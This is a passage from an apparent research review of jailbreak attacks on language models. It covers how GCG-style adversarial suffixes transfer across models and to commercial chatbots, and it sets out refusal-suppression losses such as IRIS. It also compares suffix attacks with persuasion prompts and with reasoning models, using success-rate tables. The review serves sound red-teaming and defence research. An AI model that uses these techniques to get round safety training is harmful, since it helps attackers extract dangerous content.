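Other searches have produced gibberish that works in place of an ordinary prompt. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) used strings that make Llama 2 and Vicuna write a chosen harmless sentence. One string, which contains the words "genus" and "family" among its fragments, makes Vicuna state that Porrorchis is a genus of worms in a particular family. Such a string isn't random, but a human reader would learn very little from it.

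Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for noisy strings that keep the meaning of a sentence. Their method resembles GCG, but it looks for a string from which the model can reconstruct the original sentence. They then asked models plain-English questions about the noisy text. Five models not used in the search, including GPT-4o, answered an average of 80% of questions about invented facts correctly, compared with 98% for the original text and 54% for its words shuffled among exclamation marks. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 54%, 88% and 27%. Base models could also answer some of the arithmetic questions, so the ability doesn't come from chat training.

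The models seem to do this by picking out the useful words and working out their order. Deleting a token that came from the original sentence usually changed the final activation more than deleting a noise token. Duan and colleagues also report that their search did much worse when it could not use the original words. Their strings are therefore more like badly garbled versions of the original sentences than a separate language that only the model understands.

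GCG rewards an adversarial suffix only for making a reply likely, so any meaning the suffix picks up is incidental. Duan and colleagues' search rewards a string for preserving meaning, so adversarial suffixes may not be garbled messages as those strings are. The tokens also behave differently. *Mask-GCG* (2025) tried to prune suffixes without weakening them and, on average, could remove only about 4% of the tokens from 20-token suffixes and 8% from 30-token ones. Most of the tokens should have been removable if a suffix were a few suggestive words padded with noise.

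## When attacks transfer between models, and why

If a suffix works by weakening a general refusal signal, it should also work on requests it was not made for. It may work on other models too, if they produce refusals in a similar way. Transfer between models is a bigger security problem than transfer between requests, because an attacker can find a suffix using an open surrogate model and then use it against a commercial system without ever seeing that system's weights.

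### Transfer to other requests

Suffixes fitted to one set of harmful requests often work on others. Zou and colleagues' Llama 2 suffix worked on 84% of new requests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested a wider range of topics in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They fitted GCG suffixes to 25 harmful requests, then tried them on 25 similar requests and four other test sets, including one about hate speech. On four models that had learned to refuse from supervised examples alone, the suffixes worked better on the 25 new requests than on the original 25. They also transferred well to three of the other test sets, but less well to the fourth.

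A suffix optimized on one request can also work on others. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, made one GCG suffix for each of 50 requests and tried every suffix on every request. On Llama 2, the suffixes succeeded on their own requests 34% of the time, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Picking the best suffix after seeing the results inflates its score, but even the average suffix did better on the whole set than suffixes did on their own requests. This could not happen if GCG found the best suffix for each request, so the suffixes it finds must be far from optimal.

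### The 2023 test on commercial chatbots

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* tested whether suffixes transfer to both new requests and new models. Zou and colleagues fitted two suffixes to 25 requests on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tested the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 other requests. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

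| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined into one string | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four strings works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

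The last row allows up to four attempts per request. For PaLM-2, a Google model, the team also sampled several replies and accepted a success in any of them, which makes its count even more lenient. Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification.

The low attack success rate on Claude 2 doesn't necessarily mean that the model's own refusals were more robust. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter some messages before the model processed them.

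### The distillation hypothesis

Vicuna's developers had trained it on replies from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and research on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its distilled copy. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why GPT-3.5 was the easiest target. If so, GPT-4 and Claude 2 might look safer only because nobody had attacked them through a copy. The researchers proposed distilling those models too and checking whether attacks succeeded more often.

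Their own results fit this explanation poorly. If Vicuna had inherited its weaknesses from its teacher, GPT-3.5, the Vicuna suffixes should have worked clearly better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4 or PaLM-2. They succeeded at nearly the same rate on all three, and GPT-3.5 stood out only when the suffixes were also optimized on the Guanaco models. The comparison is rough, because PaLM-2 produced extra replies and GPT-4 had a higher success rate before any suffix was added.

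Later results from RAILS, the random search without gradients, are consistent with this. Nurlanov and colleagues made strings on one open model at a time and tried them on a later version of GPT-3.5. Strings from Vicuna succeeded on 51.2% of requests, compared with 68.3% for Llama 2 and 70.7% for Qwen. A string may not have to be very strong to work on Vicuna, which could explain why strings made on it transferred less often. RAILS needed an average of 12 steps for its first success on Vicuna, compared with 173 on Llama 2.

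### Suffixes that failed to transfer

Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 procedure on 13 open models, making three suffixes for each of three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco. They judged responses with a trained classifier instead of searching for refusal phrases, and counted only the increase over the success rate without a suffix. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Some suffixes worked on open models such as MPT-7B-Chat, but the average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling. Unlike most of the other open models, these three had been through preference training for safety.

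Suffixes made on the preference-trained models did not transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. This is weaker evidence about transfer, because many of those suffixes barely worked even on the models they were made for. On the 13B version, they raised the success rate by an average of only four percentage points after searches of up to 24 hours.

Meade and colleagues conclude that preference training gives more robustness than supervised fine-tuning. Their results fit this, but the models differ in many other ways, including how much work their developers put into safety. Attacks also failed to transfer to OpenChat-3.5, which had no preference training for safety.

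One of their experiments bears on the distillation hypothesis. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of harmful requests, the copy gave harmful replies only 0.2% of the time, and the original gave none. But GCG broke the copy within the first few steps of the search, while the original was much harder to break. The copy had learned to refuse harmful requests but not to resist adversarial suffixes as well as the original did. A string that works on an imitation may therefore exploit a weakness that the original doesn't have.

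### Images transfer even less

Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, though less often between models with different architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered images to fool ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With a basic iterated gradient method, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the images, another convolutional network misclassified 36.5%, and a vision transformer misclassified 7.5%. One of the best methods they compared raised the rates for the other two models to 84.6% and 46.3%. These attacks succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label, which is much easier to achieve than making a chatbot write a harmful answer.

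Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues almost never saw that harder kind of transfer in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), which tested more than 40 open models that combine a vision network with a language model. An image optimised on one model always worked on that model within about 500 gradient steps, whether or not its language model had been through safety training. It did not work on any other model, even one with the same vision network or the same language model. Images optimised on eight models at once took about as many steps and worked on all eight, but failed on every model outside the group.

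The team then tried models that were nearly identical. Four of them had started from the same weights and differed only in how much extra image data their developers had used. An image made for the first raised the others' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. Further training on the same data also removed most of the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through the data worked only slightly better than no attack once the model had completed three passes. When the team made an image by attacking eight models closely related to the target together, it usually transferred to the target almost perfectly.

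The one exception was a model whose developers had first trained only the connector, which converts the vision network's output into vectors for the language model. No image transferred to that model. The connector may be a large part of why images transfer so badly, because different connectors can turn the same image into quite different vectors, whereas a string gives every language model the same characters. An attacker can also vary an image in far more ways than a string of twenty tokens, so the search can exploit details peculiar to one model. Schaeffer and colleagues offer no firm explanation, and they say their failures don't prove that transferable image attacks are impossible.

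Later attacks, including Gallivanone and colleagues' attack on Gemma 4, have had some success by changing the text as well as the image. The rewritten prompt may account for some of that success, so these results don't overturn the finding about attacks that change only the image.

### Suppressing refusal directly

Huang and colleagues reasoned that the suffixes that transfer best may be those that switch off refusal, as opposed to those that merely force a particular opening. Their method, IRIS, therefore rewards a suffix for both. It minimises

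−(1 − β) log p(y | x) + β Σ (r̂·h)²,

where x is the request with its suffix, y is the target reply, r̂ is the refusal direction and h is the activation at the last input token. The sum runs over the model's layers, and β sets the balance between the two terms. For y, they used the answer that the model itself gave when they removed the refusal direction from its activations.

On Llama 3, IRIS raised GCG's success on single requests from 2% to 58%. IRIS still reached about 50% with the usual "Sure, here is" target, so most of the improvement came from suppressing refusal. Suffixes made on Llama 3 also transferred better to other models. Success rose from 12% to 82% on Vicuna and from 8% to 90% on one version of Mistral, but only from 0% to 8% on Llama 2.

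For commercial models, the results depend on whether IRIS is combined with GCG, a search that starts from meaningless tokens, or AutoDAN, a search that starts from a readable prompt written by a person. The table shows how often the best suffix from Llama 3 succeeded on 50 new requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
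| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

Much of the paper's headline figure of 76% for GPT-4o comes from persuasion, since AutoDAN alone reached 56%. A non-semantic attack succeeded on 22% of requests, or 11 out of 50 instead of one. That is still a large improvement for a suffix made on a single 8B model, and it suggests that GPT-4o's refusals had something in common with Llama 3's.

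The GCG version of IRIS also succeeded on 74% of requests to a Llama 3 model defended with circuit breakers. The surrogate was the undefended Llama 3, so the two models were closely related, but the same suffixes succeeded on 90% of requests to a defended Mistral model.

*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that its attack, DSN, also transfers to black-box models. Like IRIS, DSN suppresses refusals, so the benefit of suppressing them doesn't seem to be specific to IRIS.

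### Searching on several models at once

Searching for a string that works on several surrogates can also improve transfer. GCG can do this easily only with models that share a tokeniser. RAILS uses no gradients, so it can test the same string on models with different tokenisers.

Nurlanov and colleagues report that strings made this way succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo, with up to 20 strings tried per request. The GPT-4 Turbo result comes from a different set of surrogates. The set that did best on the other two models reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 41, so the test probably had 41 requests, and the difference between 12.2% and 22.0% would be four requests.

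The paper attributes the improvement to combining different tokenisers, but the evidence for this is weak. Strings made on Llama 2 and Qwen, which have different vocabularies, succeeded more often on Gemini than strings made on Llama 2 and Vicuna (46.3% compared with 34.1%). Qwen also differs from Llama 2 in its developer and training data, so the tokeniser may not be the reason.

Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than those of 40 to 60 tokens, which worked best on the surrogate. Similarly, Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that running GCG for too many steps sometimes made its suffixes transfer less well. Longer suffixes and extra steps both seem to let the search fit the surrogate more closely.

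### Which suffixes carry over

Ball and colleagues used the 10,000 GCG suffixes they made in 2025 for each of four models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B) to study what distinguishes the suffixes that transfer. They tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. A language model judged the replies, and a person who checked 2,000 of them agreed with it 98.65% of the time.

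They measured three quantities. Let a be the model's activation at the end of the plain request, a′ its activation with the suffix added, and r̂ the refusal direction scaled to length 1.

- Refusal connectivity is a·r̂, the strength of the refusal signal before the attack.
- Suffix push is a·r̂ − a′·r̂, the amount by which the suffix weakens that signal.
- Orthogonal shift is ‖(a′ − (a′·r̂) r̂) − (a − (a·r̂) r̂)‖, the size of the change in everything else.

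In the earlier toy example of the rain poem, the suffix moved the activation from (8, 4) to (4.1, 0.9). The refusal connectivity is 8.8, the suffix push is about 5.0 and the orthogonal shift is about 0.1, so nearly all of the change is along the refusal direction.

Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to predict which pairs would succeed, allowing for some requests being easier than others and some suffixes being stronger. The first three rows of the table show how the log-odds of success change when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages. The last two rows give marginal R², the fraction of the variation that the named quantities explain.

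| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| R², all three together | 0.688 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.194 |
| R², similarity of requests alone | 0.048 | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.008 |

Suffix push was the strongest predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. One extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama 3.2. Orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which was positive on some models and negative on others.

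Similarity in meaning between two requests explained almost nothing about whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. This fits the idea that suffixes act on a general refusal signal. But a suffix's push on that signal is measured while the model processes the suffix and the new request, so it partly describes an attack already under way. An attacker without access to the target model's activations couldn't use it to predict whether a suffix would work on that model.

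Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between Qwen and Llama 3.2. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than the reverse, even though Llama 3.2 is the smaller model. They describe Llama 3.2 as more aligned, so a suffix probably has to suppress refusal more strongly to succeed on it than on Qwen. The three quantities predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen much as they did within Qwen (R² = 0.354). Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to find any reliable effect.

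Finally, they tested whether changing these quantities would change the success rate. When they reworded requests, versions with higher refusal connectivity were harder to attack, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). They also changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to reward suffix push, which raised success from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 pairs. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65% of 2,000 pairs. Each gain is the best of six settings, and rewarding either quantity too heavily made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. The results support a causal role for both quantities, but only within one small model. IRIS is better evidence that suppressing refusal helps suffixes transfer between models.

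### Similar models share weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a cause of transfer in how models represent ordinary text. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through 20 open models and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations. Their similarity score for two models is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models divided by the number that appear in either. If the models agreed on 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours, the score would be 50/150, or 0.33.

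They then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, sampling ten replies to each. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they measured how well a prompt's average score on the first model predicted whether it would succeed on the second. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models, but it was also good for some dissimilar ones. The link between similarity and prediction was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, and three of them were versions of Llama 70B. The prompts included readable role-plays as well as encodings and other non-semantic attacks, so these results aren't specific to junk strings.

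Their next experiment did include GCG and came close to the test Zou and colleagues had proposed. They fine-tuned a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, adding the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The student never trained on the teacher's replies to harmful requests. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, fine-tuning raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. In this pair and two others, prompts that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher. GCG suffixes made on the distilled student also transferred better than those made on the original student.

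This supports the distillation hypothesis in general, although it doesn't show that distillation explains the GPT-3.5 result. It also shows that a student can become a better surrogate without copying any of the teacher's refusals. A stricter test would be to train the same student on another model's answers and check whether transfer to the first teacher improves just as much.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in models' representations and that safety training's failure to generalise is not the whole cause, but that failure alone could also explain their data. If two models represent text in similar ways and both learned to refuse mainly from requests in plain language, the same strange inputs could fall outside the safety training of both. Making the models more similar would then increase the overlap, but the attacks would still work because the training covered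 too few kinds of input.

### Reasoning models and newer systems

There is much less evidence on commercial models after early 2025. Huang and colleagues report that their best suffix succeeded on 48% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model. These figures are for the version that starts from a readable prompt. When they tried all 50 ordinary GCG suffixes on each request, none succeeded on o3-mini, and the success rate on GPT-4o was 2%. Some of their prompts to o1 also failed, apparently because a filter rejected them before they reached the model.

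The newest commercial model in the 2026 RAILS transfer tests was Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, so we can't infer from them how often a junk string from a small open model would work on the strongest systems of late 2026. The search programs in *Claudini* transferred to new models more reliably than most strings do, but running them requires the target's weights.

### Shared training data or a shared flaw

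Models can share weaknesses without sharing any safety training. The prefix that made GPT-2 produce racist text transferred from a small version of the model to a larger one before safety training was common. Similar pretraining is evidently enough for some transfer, and Angell and colleagues' distillation results suggest that similar behavior on ordinary text still matters for transfer between safety-trained models.

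Safety training still affects which strings transfer. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco mostly failed on models with more extensive safety training, and suppressing refusal improved transfer between models from different companies. Most plausibly, similar pretraining gives models similar internal representations, and similar safety examples then teach them to produce refusals from similar signals. A suffix would then transfer if it weakened that shared signal enough to stop the target model from refusing. Transfer is therefore evidence of a shared weakness in how developers train models to refuse, though models probably share it in large part because of pretraining.

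Comparing finished models from different companies can't show whether suffixes transfer because of pretraining or safety training, since the models differ in both. A better experiment would apply several kinds of safety training to one base model, and the same safety training to several base models pretrained on different text. Shared pretraining would be the main cause if suffixes transferred mainly between models with the same base, and safety training would be the main cause if they transferred mainly between models with the same safety training.

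## Side-by-side tests against persuasion jailbreaks

Developers prepare mostly for attacks that people write by hand, so it matters whether those defenses also protect against suffixes and other non-semantic attacks. A few studies have run both kinds of attack on the same models.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The standard account of why jailbreaks work comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two ways safety training can fail. The first is competing objectives, in which a prompt sets a model's training to predict text and follow instructions against its training to refuse. In prefix injection, for example, the user tells the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase and then answer. Instruction training discourages the model from refusing such a harmless-looking order, and a refusal is unlikely to follow the cheerful phrase. On 32 harmful requests to GPT-4,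 this worked 22% of the time, but only 6% when the phrase was "Hello!". Forbidding the words that refusals usually contain worked 25% of the time, and never when the researchers reversed the rules. Role-play prompts exploit the same conflict with long instructions on how to stay in character.

In the second failure, mismatched generalisation, the model can understand a kind of input but never learned to refuse requests in that form. Base64 is the usual example, though it involves both failures. The attack worked on 38% of requests to Claude v1.3 when both the request and the reply were in Base64, but on none when only the request was. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening of a reply helps determine whether the model refuses, and that it has less influence when encoded. Adding prefix injection and refusal suppression to Base64 raised the success rate to 66%.

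They also argue that larger models won't fix either problem. Preference training usually penalises a model for moving too far from its base version, so the conflict between objectives is part of the training. Greater ability can widen the mismatch. GPT-3.5 was protected because it mostly failed to understand the Base64 requests, but GPT-4 could read and answer them. The evidence for this account was indirect because outsiders could not inspect how the companies had trained these models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a prominent hypothesis.

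A junk suffix doesn't fit neatly into either category. GCG searches for a suffix that produces the same kind of opening as prefix injection, and the model continues from that opening for the same reason. But the suffix contains no instruction, and asking for the opening in plain English works much less well, so instruction-following can't be what produces it. The suffix is unlike anything in the safety data, but the harmful request is still in ordinary English, which the safety data did cover, so the model fails to generalise in a different way than with Base64. It learned to refuse the request, but not to keep refusing it regardless of what text follows.

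Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a suffix still helps the attack once the response has a compliant opening, but this gap in input coverage probably lets the suffix obtain that opening in the first place. If so, training on readable attacks should do little against suffixes, because it leaves the gap open.

### Success rates under unequal conditions

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of persuasion techniques from social science and used it to generate persuasive versions of harmful requests automatically. According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), the list has forty techniques in thirteen strategies, and the ones most relevant to jailbreaks include appeals to evidence and to false authority. Within ten trials, the rewritten requests succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues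 report that they did better than recent algorithmic attacks.

Persuasive prompts and GCG are hard to compare because they were given different numbers of restarts. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) lists success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo of 94% for persuasive prompts with ten restarts and 86% for GCG with three. If every restart had the same independent chance of success, those figures would imply about 25% per restart for persuasion and 48% for GCG, which would put GCG ahead. Requests differ in difficulty, so the real per-restart rates are uncertain, but the published totals don't show which attack is stronger.

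The choice of judge can also change which of the two attacks ranks higher. The table shows Nguyen and colleagues' results for each attack, averaged across Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3.

| Judge | GCG | Persuasive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 66% | 62% |
| Trained classifier | 21% | 7% |
| StrongREJECT instructions | 27% | 53% |

Persuasion also got more attempts, with five rewrites of each request compared with one reply per GCG suffix. The term covers several different attacks, so one number can't describe its strength. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that models differ in which principles of persuasion work on them.

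### Counting the cost of each attack

One step of GCG takes far more computing than sending a prompt, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they used. It tested ten open models with GCG and two attacks whose prompts are mostly readable. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. The other attack, which the paper calls JailBroken, picks at random from eight templates, such as role-play and prefix injection, based on Wei and colleagues' work. Every attack had up to ten steps and stopped at its first success.

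Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations. A GCG step in this study tests 128 candidate suffixes and computes one gradient, which the researchers count as three more runs. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, that comes to

131 × 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 100 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

Generating a 250-token answer with the same model takes 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 250 = 3.5 × 10¹² operations, about a fiftieth as many.

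The table shows how often each attack succeeded within ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
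| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B, SafeRL version | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for GCG (from 20 to 400 trillion operations) but only 2.8-fold for the templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against gradient attacks but poorly against attacks that need little computation.

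The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes 14 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to jailbreak. That leaves only a factor of about 1.4 for any increase in the number of steps. The template figure includes the compute for the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses the same amount whatever the target, which makes the rise with model size look smaller. Ten answers of 320 tokens from the smallest model would take about 3 trillion operations, but the reported total for reaching 50% is 8.2 trillion, so the judge must account for most of it. The success rates are more informative. GCG's fell from 99% to 73% while the templates' fell from 99% to 94%, so the larger model did resist GCG better than the smaller one, at least over ten steps.

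The four Tulu versions are the same model at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning gave the best protection against all three attacks, and preference training then undid part of it. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. It hardly changed GCG's success rate but raised the templates' from 67% to 90%. Safety was not the main purpose of this stage, and the researchers suggest that its simple right-or-wrong rewards can weaken refusals. Stopping after supervised fine-tuning would be a crude way to make a model safer, because the later stages are meant to make it more capable.

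### Training on readable attacks

Comparing the two Qwen3 4B models tests more directly whether protection carries over. The SafeRL version was trained with reinforcement learning on natural-language attacks. PAIR's success rate was lower against this version, at 75% instead of 98%, and the templates' rate was almost unchanged, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. On JailbreakBench, a second set of requests that partly overlaps with HarmBench, GCG's rate rose from 28% to 63%.

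Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training and the attack, since GCG finds strings unlike any natural-language prompt. That explains why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model nearly twice as vulnerable. Perhaps the model learned to open agreeably and then steer towards a safe answer, which would make "Sure, here is" easier to obtain, but nobody has tested this. With only one pair of models, it is safest to conclude that training against readable attacks can fail to protect against suffixes, without assuming that it generally makes suffix attacks stronger.

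Protection also varied by subject. On the SafeRL model, the templates needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% success on harassment as on cybercrime. The researchers suspect that safety data covers some kinds of harm much more thoroughly than others.

They also tried a form of GCG that takes less compute, in which they made the suffixes on a surrogate model and then used them on Qwen3 8B. These suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The paper is inconsistent about the surrogate. Its description of the models lists Tulu 3 8B after preference training, but both results tables, the discussion and the figures list Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is almost certainly the one they used. They report no success rate for Qwen3 8B without a suffix, so some of the 15% may not be due to transfer.

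The study's comparisons between attacks are less reliable than its comparisons between models. It ran GCG for only ten steps, which is a very short search (Nguyen and colleagues used 250), and tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters. Two of the eight templates use Base64, so the template column doesn't measure persuasion alone. The paper's worked example also shows unaltered requests among the template attempts.

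The most serious problem is that the judge scored answers against the latest version of the request, not the original. In one published example, PAIR began with a request for help downloading pirated files undetected. After nine rewrites, the request was about how to share open-source software efficiently, and the judge scored the harmless answer as a success. GCG can't gain from this error, because the original request always stays in the prompt. Part of PAIR's lead over GCG is therefore an artefact, but this error doesn't explain GCG's rise on the SafeRL model.

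### A shared limit on unnatural text

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared attacks under a common rule about how strange a prompt could be. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. From those counts they computed a perplexity for every run of eight tokens in a prompt:

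(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7),

where each p is the estimated probability of a token given the one before it. Rare pairs of tokens raise the perplexity. They set the limit at 38,276, which 99.9% of ordinary text satisfies. This is a generous limit. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that considered every token equally likely would have a perplexity of 32,000, and text can be even more surprising than that and still pass.

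Ordinary GCG suffixes nearly always break the limit, so the researchers changed each attack to consider only strings within it. The table gives average success rates on 300 HarmBench requests to ten small open models.

| Attack | No limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random search inside a written template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (starts from a readable prompt) | 22% | 19% |
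| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (builds a suffix from likely tokens) | 10% | 10% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searches over tokens clearly outperform attacks written by language models, even when the text has to be fairly natural. The top row doesn't clearly support this, because that attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, also uses a long handwritten prompt. *For Research Purpose Only* reports that a version of the prompt written for GPT-4o succeeded 72% of the time without any search. Adding random search and reusing suffixes that had already worked raised this to 100%, so the prompt alone was enough for most of the successes.

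GCG against PAIR is a fairer comparison. GCG did better on nine of the ten models in Boreiko and colleagues' study, but PAIR did better on almost every model in Ehghaghi and colleagues' study. The two studies share no models, but differences between their judges probably explain part of the disagreement. Boreiko and colleagues' judge compared each reply with the original request, so PAIR got no credit when its prompts drifted to a harmless question. Their GCG searches also weren't limited to ten steps.

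The result also depends on how strict the limit is. Tightening it so that only 95% of ordinary text would pass cut the random-search attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B from about 62% to about 25%. At least on this model, the attack relies heavily on rare combinations of tokens.

A search can also produce coherent text from the start. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) aim for any reply with the intended meaning instead of one fixed opening, and keep the added text coherent as it grows. They report an average success rate of 99.71% on 26 open models, so PAIR's 13% is a poor guide to how well readable prompts can work. Junk suffixes that Huang and colleagues made on Llama 3 had some success on GPT-4o, which contradicts the paper's claim that gibberish can't transfer between models because it overfits the one it was made for. The paper's opening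 example adds a claimed educational purpose to a request, which is an ordinary pretext. If the search mostly finds additions like that, it automates persuasion and is weak evidence about non-semantic attacks.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning might help more against persuasion, since a model that thinks through a request could notice a false pretext. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against any of the attacks. Forty human testers trying to get forbidden answers from o1-preview needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level were also less likely to work at higher ones, with success falling from 36% to 19%.

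Longer reasoning didn't help against an automated attacker that kept rewording harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the attacker removing the harmful intent until an answer no longer broke the rules, much as PAIR did with the file-sharing request. If so, the test measured the difference between the judge's standards and the developers' policy, and the model wasn't persuaded of anything.

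Longer reasoning did help against optimised inputs. The researchers trained embedding vectors to make the models give a particular wrong answer to arithmetic problems, such as the correct answer plus one. On nearly every task, this attack succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer. A version of o1 that accepts images also labelled adversarially altered pictures more accurately with more reasoning. But these tests had clear right answers and didn't involve refusals, so they don't show that longer reasoning stops an adversarial suffix from obtaining a harmful answer.

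In smaller open models, the benefit of more reasoning seems to depend on whether the model has a clear rule to apply. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With a prompt telling it to ignore planted instructions, QwQ-32B's success rate at ignoring them rose from about 35% to 75%. Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of plainly worded harmful requests at every limit.

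*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. TAP, one of the attacks tested, resembles PAIR but explores several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones. Each cell gives the attack's success rate on the ordinary model, then on the reasoning model.

| Family | Adversarial suffix | TAP | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
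| DeepSeek | 0%, 47.4% | 3.7%, 81.5% | 26.0%, 26.2% |
| Qwen | 0%, 42.3% | 40.7%, 81.5% | 26.1%, 31.3% |
| Llama | 23.1%, 0% | 48.1%, 25.9% | 59.6%, 65.9% |

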